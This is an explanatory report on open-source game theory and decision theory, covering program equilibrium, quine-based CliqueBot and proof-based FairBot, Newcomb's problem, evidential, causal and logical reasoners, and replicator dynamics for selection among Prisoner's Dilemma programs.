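# Which decision procedures survive when programs can read each other's source code

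## The question and the concepts it needs

A decision procedure is a rule, written as a program, that takes a description of a situation and returns an action. When two such programs meet in a game, each may receive the other's source code before it acts, so its action can depend on how the other works. Game theorists study these meetings under the names program equilibrium and open-source game theory. Evolutionary game theory adds a population in which programs with higher payoffs leave more copies. Combining the two lets researchers study which decision procedures survive, and the answer bears on a dispute about rational choice among philosophers since 1969.

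Take a large population of three programs. DefectBot always defects. CliqueBot cooperates with an exact copy of its own code and defects against everything else. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, write out all three in a few lines of pseudocode each. The programs meet in random pairs, read each other's code and play once. Two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 0 each. None of the three ever cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no other outcome occurs, and the program in each row earns:

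| | against DefectBot | against CliqueBot | against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CliqueBot | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| FairBot | 0 | 0 | 2 |

CliqueBot and FairBot get nothing when they play each other. CliqueBot defects because FairBot's code differs from its own. No proof exists that CliqueBot cooperates, so FairBot defects too. FairBot gets 2 against a copy of itself, which is less obvious because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Barasz and colleagues prove that both cooperate.

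Now suppose each program's share of the population grows with its earnings. DefectBot always earns 0, while CliqueBot and FairBot each earn twice their own share. If the population starts with 80% DefectBot, 15% FairBot and 5% CliqueBot, the earnings are 0, 0.30 and 0.10, against a population average of 0.05. Both cooperative programs therefore grow while DefectBot shrinks. FairBot grows faster, and as it spreads, the average rises above what CliqueBot earns. CliqueBot then shrinks too, and FairBot eventually makes up the whole population. If CliqueBot starts with 15% and FairBot with 5%, CliqueBot takes over instead.

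When programs cannot read each other's code, CliqueBot cannot check whether its opponent's code matches its own, and FairBot cannot prove that its opponent will cooperate, so both defect. All three programs then earn 0, so selection favors none of them. Under the game's payoffs, a program that cooperated anyway would do worse than all three.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. The standard payoffs are those of Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, with the row player's payoff written first:

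| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2. If the other player defects, defecting yields 0 and cooperating yields −1. Defection is better by 1 in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation. Equivalently, a cooperator gives up 1 so that the other player gains 3. Two cooperators therefore gain 2 each, but either would do better by keeping the 1 and still receiving the 3.

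A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player could gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only one in this game, because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 0 to −1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from 2 to 3 by defecting. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, adds that the payoffs must include everything the players care about. If defectors also lose their reputation, that loss belongs in the table, and the game may no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

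When programs can read each other's source code, the payoffs stay the same, but players choose programs instead of actions. In this program game, each player submits a program, the programs receive each other's code, and their actions determine the payoffs in the ordinary game, called the base game. The dominance argument holds the other player's action fixed, so it compares two entries in the same column of the payoff table. But a player who switches programs may change the opponent's action, and therefore the column. For example, two CliqueBots each earn 2, while a player who submits any other program against a CliqueBot meets defection and earns at most 0. The two CliqueBots therefore form a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the program game. Their cooperation is narrow because, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, CliqueBot defects against a program that works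 identically but is formatted differently.

Two DefectBots also remain in equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if two actions form a Nash equilibrium in the base game, two programs that play those actions regardless of input form an equilibrium in the program game. They also show that if programs learn nothing about each other, choosing a program amounts to choosing an action, so the program game reduces to the base game. Reading code thus adds cooperative equilibria without removing mutual defection. The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which to expect, so a theory of selection is needed.

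### Newcomb's problem and three ways to choose

A player who knows that the opponent runs the same program faces a further puzzle. The dominance argument recommends defection, but two copies of a program given the same input return the same output, so the outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects cannot occur. Philosophers know this puzzle best from Newcomb's problem.

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. A chooser faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already studied the chooser, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the chooser would take only that box. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets her accuracy at 99%. The argument for taking both boxes is that the million is already there or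 it isn't, so taking both yields $1,000 more in either case. The argument for taking only the opaque box is that people who do so usually leave with a million.

Three decision theories answer the puzzle. In each, the chooser calculates an action's expected value by multiplying the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adding the results, then takes the action with the highest total. The theories differ in which probability they use, that is, in what the chooser should suppose about the rest of the world when she supposes that she takes a given action. In the formulas below, V is the value of the outcome, A is the act, a is one of the available actions, and E stands for expected value.

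An evidential reasoner picks the action with the highest

E[V | A = a],

the value to be expected given the information that the act is a. Everything that correlates with the act shifts with it. Given one-boxing, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, which makes one-boxing worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Given two-boxing, the box is full with probability 0.01, and the total is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. The evidential reasoner takes one box.

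A causal reasoner picks the action with the highest

E[V | do(A = a)].

The operator "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets the act to a, disconnects the act from its usual causes, and recalculates only the act's effects. The box was filled before the act, so the probability p that it contains the 1,000,000 does not change. One-boxing is then worth p × 1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × 1,000,000 + 1,000, which is higher for every p. The causal reasoner therefore takes both boxes, the predictor usually foresees this, and the average payoff is 11,000.

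A logical reasoner picks the action with the highest

E[V | do(F = a)],

where F is the output of its own decision function on the problem at hand. The formula has the same "do" as the causal one, applied further back. Setting F to "one box" changes the chooser's act, and it also changes the prediction, because the predictor worked from a model of that same function. The totals are again 990,000 and 11,000, and the logical reasoner takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the chooser and the predictor's model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither influences the other, but if both work, nobody should imagine them giving different answers to the same sum.

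Since the evidential and logical formulas give the same totals here, it takes another case to tell them apart. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, works through one with numbers. Imagine that smoking is harmless, but that a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. Among smokers 75% carry the gene, against 10% of non-smokers; 80% of carriers develop cancer, against 20% of everyone else. Cancer costs 100 and smoking is worth 5. Given smoking, the chance of cancer is 65%, for a total of −60. Given abstaining, it is 26%, for a total of −26. The evidential reasoner abstains, and gives up 5 for no benefit, since abstaining does nothing to the gene. The causal reasoner smokes. So does the logical reasoner, because a gene does not run anybody's decision function or model it. (Some defenders of evidential theory have refined it so that it recommends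 smoking, but those refinements, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, also make it take both boxes.)

In a game against an exact copy with the standard payoffs, a causal reasoner holds the copy's action fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q − 1 and defecting is worth 3q, so the causal reasoner defects. The copy defects for the same reason, and both get 0. An evidential reasoner treats its own cooperation as conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates, so it compares 2 with 0 and cooperates. A logical reasoner makes the same comparison because a single function produces both actions. The argument for cooperating is older than any of these formulas. Barasz and colleagues trace it to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s, and quote a later version from J. V. Howard, who compared two rational players to two good students given the same arithmetic problem.

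Cooperation can be the better choice even when the copy is imperfect. Suppose that the opponent's action matches one's own with probability m, whichever action one takes. Cooperating is then worth 2m − (1 − m) = 3m − 1 and defecting is worth 3(1 − m), so cooperating is better when m exceeds two thirds. At 80%, the totals are 1.4 and 0.6. Topper makes the same point about an 80% match with different payoffs, and adds that if the opponent's action has nothing to do with a logical reasoner's own function, the reasoner holds that action fixed and defects, just as a causal reasoner would. If the opponent reads the code first, its action does depend on the function it has read, much as the predictor's does in Newcomb's problem. Barasz and colleagues accordingly describe the Prisoner's Dilemma with exchanged source code as analogous to that problem.

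The logical formula is the least finished of the three. A function that returns "one box" on some input could not have returned anything else, so a logical reasoner who evaluates the alternative is reasoning about an impossibility. The formula also requires specifying which things in the world depend on F. Pearl worked out how to recover causal structure from data and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has done the same for dependence on a function's output, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In twin and predictor examples this dependence is stipulated, but with real programs it has to be worked out.

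### Selection

Nothing so far says how common each kind of program will become. The usual tool is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. The derivation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) starts from generations. Let x be a type's share of the population, f its average payoff, and f̄ the average payoff of the whole population, on a scale that keeps all payoffs positive. If offspring are proportional to payoff, the type's share in the next generation is x·f/f̄, a change of x(f − f̄)/f̄. For small steps this becomes a differential equation. Dropping the common divisor f̄ alters the speed of the process and not its path, which leaves the form that the textbook chapter *Replicator Dynamics* uses:

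dx/dt = x(f − f̄).

A type's share grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. Adding the same constant to every payoff changes nothing, so the −1 in the standard payoffs is not a problem. A type with a share of zero stays at zero, so the equation can change the shares of programs already present but never adds a new one. Under random matching, f is the type's average payoff against all types, weighted by how common each one is.

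Now suppose that no program can read any other, so that each simply cooperates or defects. Let p be the share of cooperators. A cooperator earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, a defector earns 3p, and the population average is 2p. Putting these into the equation gives

dp/dt = p(3p − 1 − 2p) = −p(1 − p),

which is negative for every p between 0 and 1. Cooperators always lose ground. Start with 99% of them and they are down to half after 4.6 units of time and to 1% after 9.2. Meanwhile the population's average payoff falls from 1.98 to 0.02, so selection makes everyone poorer, cooperators and defectors alike. The contrast with readable code is stark. Duclaux and colleagues ran replicator dynamics with the same payoffs and random matching on eight programs that read each other fully, and every population they simulated ended in complete cooperation.

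To say that a population has settled, one also wants to know what happens when something new turns up. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the concept for this in 1973. Write π(s, t) for what strategy s earns against strategy t. Then s is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, for every other strategy m,

1. π(s, s) ≥ π(m, s), and
2. if those two are equal, π(s, m) > π(m, m).

Both conditions come from comparing the payoffs of the old population and the mutants. When a small fraction ε of mutants enters a population of s, a member of the old population earns (1 − ε)π(s, s) + επ(s, m), and a mutant earns (1 − ε)π(m, s) + επ(m, m). When ε is tiny, the first terms determine which earns more. If they are equal, the second terms, which come from the rare meetings with mutants, determine it. Condition 1 alone means that s is a Nash equilibrium against itself, and condition 2 is an additional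 requirement.

Blind defection passes this test easily, because a lone cooperator earns −1 where the defectors earn 0. DefectBot fails it in the opening population, where programs can read each other's source code. A CliqueBot mutant earns 0 against DefectBot, the same as DefectBot earns against itself, but two CliqueBots earn 2 when they meet, while DefectBot earns 0 against CliqueBot. A population of DefectBots is therefore in equilibrium but can still be invaded. The first CliqueBot meets only DefectBots and earns the same as they do, so selection can favour CliqueBots only after a second one appears by chance.

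Ties can also persist. In a population of FairBots, a CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, earns 2, the same as the FairBots earn from it and from each other. The shares of the two then change by chance, which is called neutral drift, so FairBot is not evolutionarily stable in the strict sense either. The definition is also limited to one kind of mutant at a time.

### The order of work

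Getting from a theory of rational choice to a claim about survival takes six steps, and the choices made at each one affect the conclusion. The first step is to turn the procedures into programs. A formula such as E[V | do(F = a)] can run only once someone has specified the actions, the probabilities and what depends on what. Topper uses a program that always defects to stand in for the causal reasoner, because the causal reasoner defects in every one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The next step is to work out the outcome for every pair of programs, including each program against itself. This is easy for DefectBot and hard for two programs that each act on what they can establish about the other. The result is a table of payoffs like the one for the three programs above.

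That table does not include how often each pair meets. The simplest assumption is random matching, under which blind cooperators die out. If programs share an origin and meet their relatives more often than they would by chance, cooperators receive more of the benefits that cooperators provide. Once the matching is fixed, selection can be modelled with either the replicator equation or a simulation. For the simulation, Topper suggests pairing 10,000 agents at random for 100 rounds, after which 1% reproduce, with high earners more likely to do so, 1% die, with low earners more likely to do so, and 0.1% switch to a random type. Those random switches matter for the fifth step, which is to test the survivors against programs that were absent at the start, since a program may have survived only because nothing in the original list could exploit it.

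Philosophers disagree most about how to interpret a procedure's survival. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a decision theory by how much utility its followers achieve, and by that standard a procedure that takes over a population has much in its favor. Causal theorists such as James Joyce reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. If they are right, a population of one-boxers shows only that the predictor rewarded one-boxing, and whether one-boxing was rational remains an open question.

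## Writing a decision theory as a program

To enter any of the three theories in a population, a programmer must decide what the program assumes about its opponent, which kinds of dependence between the two programs' outputs it considers, how much it computes before acting, and whether it chooses among acts or among whole programs. The theories leave much of this open, so two programmers who both set out to write "the evidential reasoner" can submit programs that behave differently and earn different payoffs.

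### Three programs that differ in one line

Write C for cooperating and D for defecting, and let p be the chance that the opponent cooperates. As before, cooperating is worth 3p − 1 and defecting is worth 3p. All three theories accept this arithmetic, so they can share a main routine:

```
choose(opponent):
    for each act a in {C, D}:
        p = chance(opponent, a)
        value[a] = 3p − 1 if a is C, 3p if a is D
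    return the act with the higher value (D if they tie)
```

They disagree about the chance that the opponent cooperates:

```
causal:      chance(opponent, a) = P(opponent plays C)
evidential:  chance(opponent, a) = P(opponent plays C | I play a)
logical:     chance(opponent, a) = P(opponent plays C | do(choose(opponent) = a))
```

The right-hand side of the causal line does not contain a, so p is the same for both acts and defecting always yields 1 more than cooperating. The other two lines can give different values of p for C and D.

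*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the dispute between the first two lines. Causal decision theorists argue that an act under your control should not change your beliefs about things it does not affect. Evidential decision theorists reply that if an act is more likely in some states than in others, taking it gives you information about the state, regardless of what causes what.

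Altair (2023) argues for the logical approach using the calculator comparison in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, which first appeared in 2013. Two groups with no contact each build a machine and set it to multiply 758,439 by 990,452. Suppose someone has checked that both machines work but has not yet seen either answer. An ordinary causal model treats the two answers as independent, because the state of each machine is known and nothing else physical connects them. It therefore assigns a probability of one half to one machine showing an even third digit and the other an odd one, although the true probability is zero. Altair fixes this by adding a node to the model for the product itself, with an arrow to each machine. A logical reasoner adds a similar node for the output of its own decision procedure.

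The table below shows each program's move when it is given its opponent's type but has not yet computed the opponent's move. The conditional cooperator correctly predicts its opponent's move and makes the same one.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Copy of itself | Conditional cooperator | The other two reasoners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | D | D | D | D | D against both |
| Evidential | D | D | C | C | D against causal; against logical, C only if it expects their acts to match often enough |
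| Logical | D | D | C | C | D against causal; against evidential, C only if it counts that program's output as dependent on its own |

All three programs exploit CooperateBot, because it cooperates whatever they do and 3 is more than 2. FairBot does not, and Altair therefore denies that such a program fully captures the logical theory: it "wastes" cooperation on opponents that would have cooperated anyway. (PrudentBot is an attempt to fix this.)

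The outcome when the evidential and logical reasoners meet depends on settings that their theories leave open. Suppose the evidential program estimates that the two programs' acts match 80% of the time, while the logical program's author has decided that the two run different functions. The evidential reasoner then cooperates and gets −1, and the logical reasoner defects and gets 3. Under other settings, both cooperate, both defect, or the logical reasoner cooperates while the evidential reasoner defects. If one of these programs drives the other out of a population, the cause may be one of these settings rather than its theory.

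### The two-thirds threshold

Let u be the chance that the opponent cooperates if the reasoner cooperates, and v the chance that it cooperates if the reasoner defects. Cooperating is worth 3u − 1 and defecting is worth 3v, so the evidential reasoner cooperates when

u − v > 1/3.

If the two acts match with probability m whichever act the reasoner takes, u − v is 2m − 1, and the condition reduces to the earlier rule, m > 2/3. When the matching rates differ, the condition depends only on u − v. For example, if an opponent cooperates 40% of the time with cooperators and never with defectors, cooperating is still better, with an expected payoff of 0.2 compared with 0 for defecting.

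The threshold depends on the payoffs. In the twin dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares use, mutual cooperation pays $1,000,000 each, mutual defection pays $1,000 each, and a lone defector gets $1,001,000 while the cooperator gets nothing. With these payoffs, cooperating is better when m exceeds 50.05%. Everitt and colleagues observe that in Newcomb's problem, too, the theories disagree even when the predictor is barely better than chance, if the stakes are high enough.

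The reasoner still needs values for u and v, and it could take them from a record of past play. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, work out what data each theory requires. An evidential reasoner can observe what similar agents did and earned in the same situation. A causal reasoner needs an experiment that assigns acts at random, in a way that no predictor could have foreseen. Nobody has described an experiment that would provide the data a logical reasoner needs.

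A record works even when the opponent's code is hidden, but selection can make it out of date. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if everyone followed the evidential theory, nobody would smoke in the smoking problem, so smoking would no longer be correlated with the disease. An evidential reasoner in that population would be relying on figures from a different population. Similarly, matching rates measured in a mixed population of programs go out of date as one type spreads.

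Altair's reasoner instead keeps a list of the procedures its opponent might be running, with a probability for each. Let s be the probability that the opponent runs the reasoner's own procedure, and suppose that the other procedures on the list cooperate with average probability n whatever the reasoner does. Then u = s + (1 − s)n and v = (1 − s)n, so u − v = s. The reasoner should cooperate when s is greater than 1/3. This agrees with the two-thirds rule. If the other procedures cooperate half the time and s = 1/3, the two players' acts match with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

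A program that can read its opponent's code can work out what the opponent will do instead of estimating it. This keeps the program from cooperating with DefectBot by mistake, but it has a drawback for an evidential reasoner.

### Knowing too much

If the evidential reasoner runs its opponent's code before choosing, it knows the opponent's output, so u and v are both 1 or both 0. It then defects either way, because defecting yields 3 rather than 2 if the opponent cooperates, and 0 rather than −1 if the opponent defects.

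This does no harm against CooperateBot. But a conditional cooperator can detect that the program will defect whatever it finds, so it defects too, and both get 0. If the evidential reasoner had not looked, each would have gotten 2.

The same thing happens in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts the million in one box if she expects the chooser to take only that box on seeing it full. MacDermott and colleagues explain that an evidential reasoner who sees the million takes both boxes, because her choice no longer tells her anything about their contents. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the box empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential reasoner averages $11,000, while someone bound in advance to leave the $1,000 whenever the million is there averages $990,010. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an evidential reasoner would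 pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what the boxes contain.

Predicting its own output can also mislead an evidential reasoner. It cannot condition on an act to which it gives zero probability, so Everitt and colleagues require its model to give every act a positive probability. Random errors would ensure this, but Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in which they lead the reasoner to choose badly. An evidential reasoner chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray flips her choice, and she must then pay $1,000 for a hospital check. If she is nearly certain that she will take the $1, then taking the $100 is evidence that a ray has hit her, so she takes the $1.

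Two copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma can run into the same trouble. Suppose each copy's act flips independently 1% of the time. If the reasoner thinks their shared procedure is equally likely to return C or D, then u is 0.98 and v is 0.02, and it cooperates. If it is already 99.9% sure that the procedure returns C, u is 0.99 but v rises to 0.90. This is because its own defection would most likely be an error, which is no evidence about the copy's act. Cooperating is then worth 1.97 and defecting 2.70, so an evidential reasoner that is sufficiently confident that it will cooperate with its copy has a reason to defect.

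The logical reasoner avoids this by checking, once it finds that the opponent outputs C, whether the opponent would still have done so if `choose(opponent)` had returned D. It defects against CooperateBot, which would have, and cooperates with the conditional cooperator, which would not. MacDermott and colleagues call this "updateless" and trace it to a combination of two changes: the reasoner picks a rule for responding to observations instead of a single act, and it does not condition on the observation when comparing rules. They also describe an "updateful" logical theory, which does condition on the observation and takes both transparent boxes. A programmer who makes the logical reasoner treat the opponent's computed output as settled therefore loses the cooperation that the theory was meant to secure.

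### Choosing an act or choosing a program

So far the causal reasoner has been deliberating during the match. By then the opponent has already received its code, and nothing the reasoner does can change that, so it defects. The same theory can also be applied one step earlier, when a player chooses which program to submit. The opponent will read that program, so a causal reasoner counts the opponent's response as an effect of the choice.

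Suppose the player expects to meet a conditional cooperator with probability g, DefectBot with probability h and CooperateBot with probability k, and suppose two conditional cooperators cooperate with each other. The submissions are worth:

| Submission | Expected payoff | With g = 0.5, h = 0.3, k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 3k | 0.6 |
| CooperateBot | 2g + 2k − h | 1.1 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2g + 2k | 1.4 |

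The conditional cooperator has a higher expected payoff than CooperateBot whenever there is any chance of meeting DefectBot. It also does better than DefectBot when 2g > k, meaning that conditional cooperators are more than half as common as unconditional ones. A causal reasoner who believes both conditions hold submits a conditional cooperator without abandoning causal decision theory. If the reasoner expects to meet only DefectBots, a conditional cooperator and DefectBot both earn 0, so the reasoner has no preference between them.

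This works because the opponent reads the submission. Choosing a rule instead of an act is not enough. MacDermott and colleagues consider a causal reasoner that chooses a rule while facing a twin with the same source code. It still defects, because changing its own rule has no physical effect on the twin's. Timing matters for the same reason. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a causal reasoner who would accept a binding commitment to take one box if it takes effect before the predictor makes the prediction. After that, the reasoner has no reason to bind herself.

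Causal reasoners who choose a program can reach cooperation through ordinary cause and effect, but only if the submission is binding and they see the game coming. Yudkowsky and Soares object that commitments take foresight and sometimes money, and prefer a theory under which agents act as they would have committed themselves to act. Defenders of act choice can answer that players often face situations they had no chance to commit to in advance, and that a theory of choice should cover those cases. Evidential reasoners also have to choose whether to evaluate acts or policies. Everitt and colleagues find two natural ways to extend the evidential theory to a series of decisions, one that updates on the next act and one that updates on the whole policy, but only one way to extend the causal theory.

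In a study of selection, the program that goes into the population depends on whether the reasoner it represents chooses acts or chooses a program to submit. Topper represents the causal reasoner with a program that always defects, which fits a reasoner that chooses acts. But causal reasoners that choose programs might have submitted every program in a population of conditional cooperators.

### What if this function returned something else?

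Nobody yet knows a general way to carry out the `do` in the logical line. If `choose(opponent)` returns C, evaluating D means assuming that it returns D, which is impossible. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so logic alone cannot determine what the opponent would have done.

Yudkowsky and Soares first write their theory with an operator that makes a chosen logical statement true and adjusts everything else to fit, but they concede that it is unclear how to define such an operator. Their working version instead takes as input a diagram of everything that depends on the decision function's output. In a population of programs, someone would have to draw a diagram for every pair.

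A player could instead ask, "What if I used another function?" This question involves no contradiction, since the player could have run different code. But the predictor has modelled the function that the player actually runs, so the player would also have to imagine that model giving a different answer, which raises the original problem again.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. The comparison is weaker for short programs, because the mathematician does not know which of the two is impossible, whereas a program that can read its own ten lines may be able to work out what it returns. According to the online entry *causal decision theory*, most supporters of the logical theory think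 that completing it requires a formal account of such suppositions, but some major contributors do not.

A related problem is deciding which other programs count as running the same function. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* illustrates this with a voter who is considering staying home. Should she imagine that only her own vote changes, or that everyone sufficiently similar to her stays home too? The answer depends on what "sufficiently similar" means, and Yudkowsky and Soares use two different standards.

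In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the function's output depends on the reasoner's whole model of the world, including what she values. In the smoking problem, they treat a person who enjoys smoking and an otherwise identical person who slightly dislikes it as running separate functions, so one output can vary while the other stays fixed. By that standard, two logical reasoners with slightly different beliefs would defect against each other. But in another example, ten people can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten do. Yudkowsky and Soares treat these ten decisions as linked because the voters reason symmetrically, although the example doesn't give them identical beliefs.

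Reading code makes the question harder. When program F meets a near-copy G, each receives the other's code, so their inputs differ even if the two always behave identically. Only exact copies receive the same input. A logical reasoner with a strict standard therefore gets 0 against a reformatted version of itself, as CliqueBot does. A loose standard exposes it to a program that copies all of its code except the last line, which says "return D". That program gets 3 and the reasoner gets −1. Altair wrote in 2013 that deciding where to place the logical nodes was not yet an algorithmic process, and MacDermott and colleagues still knew of no method in 2023. Anyone who enters a logical reasoner in a tournament today therefore has to choose the standard themselves.

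### Theories that selection cannot tell apart

Sjölander (2026) uses separate variables for an agent's decision theory and its act in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. Setting the act variable shows what that act would earn. Sjölander compares theories by setting the theory variable instead, which shows what people would earn on average if a policy-maker could make all of them follow a given theory.

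In Newcomb's problem, whether the evidential or the causal theory does better depends on how much switching theories changes the prediction. Suppose everyone switches from the evidential theory to the causal one, and let Δ be the resulting increase in the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing. The causal theory does better when Δ is smaller than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is 0.001 for $1,000 and $1,000,000. If the predictor responds to the theory itself and is right 99% of the time, Δ is 0.98 and the evidential theory does better by $979,000 on average. If she uses only age and education, which the switch doesn't change, Δ is 0 and the causal theory does better by $1,000.

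Two theories therefore earn the same if they recommend the same act and the predictor treats their followers alike. Sjölander proposes personal decision theory, under which people should maximize their own expected payoff instead of the average for their population. In Newcomb's problem, its followers take both boxes, as followers of causal decision theory do, and earn the same amount. Their earnings would differ only if one group were harder to predict.

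Selection has the same limitation. If two types have shares x and y and average payoffs f₁ and f₂, then under the replicator equation the ratio x/y grows at the rate f₁ − f₂. When the payoffs are equal, selection leaves the ratio unchanged, and any change comes from neutral drift. If the evidential and logical reasoners are coded to cooperate with each other as well as with their own copies, their rows in the payoff table are identical, and selection on that table cannot show which theory is better. MacDermott and colleagues find that an updateless version of the evidential theory agrees with the logical theory in Newcomb's problem, its transparent version and the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. The two seem to differ only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly posed, such as the smoking case.

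A game can separate two theories only if they act differently in it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmail problem that separates the ordinary evidential reasoner from the logical one. A homeowner hears a rumor of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor has promised to send her a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of these is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay. When the letter arrives, the evidential reasoner pays, because paying would be evidence that the house has no termites. The logical reasoner refuses, because the termites do not depend on her decision function. If the population also plays this game, the two types no longer earn the same.

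Selection can also favor one program over another that follows the same theory. Two logical reasoners whose source code differs only in formatting make the same choices for the same reasons, but a CliqueBot written to match one of them will cooperate with that one and defect against the other.

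## Programs that compare code or run each other

A program that receives its opponent's code has two simple ways to use it: compare the text with its own, or run it and respond to the result. Both methods can produce cooperation, and neither requires working out what would have happened if a function had returned something else. They differ in which opponents they cooperate with and in how well they do when most of the population defects.

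### The program game

Take a base game in which player i's payoff from a pair of actions is uᵢ. Let Σ be the set of programs that the players may submit, and let run(p, q) be the action that program p returns when it receives the text of program q. If player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q, player 1 earns

U₁(p, q) = u₁(run(p, q), run(q, p)),

and the same formula with u₂ gives player 2's payoff. The pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if U₁(p, q) ≥ U₁(p′, q) and U₂(p, q) ≥ U₂(p, q′) for all programs p′ and q′ in Σ.

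The formula has a value only if both programs return an action. Duclaux and colleagues ensure this by admitting only sets of programs that all halt against each other. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) also allows a default, under which a program that never halts counts as defecting.

Several people invented this game independently. Oesterheld credits Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) with the first proofs that it permits cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) later proved the same result, and Tennenholtz coined the term "program equilibrium". All four used the program this report calls CliqueBot.

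CliqueBot needs its own text to compare with the opponent's. The rules of the game can supply it as a second input. Otherwise the program has to rebuild it, which looks impossible at first, because a program that contained a full quotation of itself would have to be longer than itself. The solution is to store a template and insert the template into itself. Here is CliqueBot in three lines of Python:

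```
t = 't = %r\nme = t %% t\nmove = "C" if opponent == me else "D"'
me = t % t
move = "C" if opponent == me else "D"
```

The first line stores the template. The second replaces `%r` with the quoted template and `%%` with `%`, so `me` holds the exact text of all three lines. The third line makes the comparison. A program that reproduces its own text is called a quine.

### What copies can sustain

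Write K for CliqueBot and p for any other program. As the opening section showed, p meets defection, so

U(p, K) ≤ 0 < 2 = U(K, K),

and two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium. The proof uses nothing about p except that its text is different, so a more sophisticated program does no better. The inequality is also strict, which makes CliqueBot evolutionarily stable. CooperateBot, which can drift into a population of FairBots, earns −1 among CliqueBots.

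Comparing code can sustain many other outcomes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, restate the general result, which Tennenholtz proved and which game theorists call a folk theorem. It concerns each player's minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold her if she responds as well as possible. A set of expected payoffs is achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if

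1. the players could produce it in the base game by randomizing independently, and
2. it gives every player at least her minimax payoff.

To reach a given outcome, the players submit the same program, which states what each of them should do. If the opponent submitted the same text, the program plays its player's part. If not, it plays a strategy that holds the opponent to her minimax payoff.

In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax payoff is 0, since a player can guarantee at least 0 by submitting DefectBot and the opponent can hold them to 0 by always defecting. If the players cooperate with probabilities a and b, they earn 3b − a and 3a − b. Every choice of a and b that gives both players at least 0 is therefore an equilibrium outcome. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan 2026), Oesterheld gives the example of one player who always cooperates and another who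 cooperates 60% of the time. With the standard payoffs they earn 0.8 and 2.4. The second player could cooperate as little as one third of the time, at which point the first earns 0 and the second about 2.67. She could not defect all the time, because the first player would then earn −1 and would do better with DefectBot.

In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet took up the subject again as a theory of commitment. In their theory, a program that reads another program is one example of a device that commits its owner to an action that depends on the other side's commitment. Duclaux and colleagues list company bylaws and government constitutions as other examples.

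The theorem allows so many equilibria that it is little help in predicting what will happen. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) points out that in some games these equilibria include outcomes much worse for everyone than the equilibria of the base game. That cannot happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection already gives each player the minimax payoff. Selection narrows the range a little. Suppose the members of a clique follow the 60% deal and take each role equally often. They average 1.6 against each other, so their clique grows more slowly among DefectBots than an equally common clique of full cooperators.

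### A changed comment

CliqueBot defects against a program that differs from it only in formatting. Critch adds that changing a comment also ends cooperation, as does writing one program in C++ and the other in Python. Oesterheld's example is a player who writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" when the other has written "if they are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect." The players had the same idea, but both programs defect and both players get 0. They could avoid this by agreeing on a text beforehand, but authors who work separately, perhaps years apart, can't do that.

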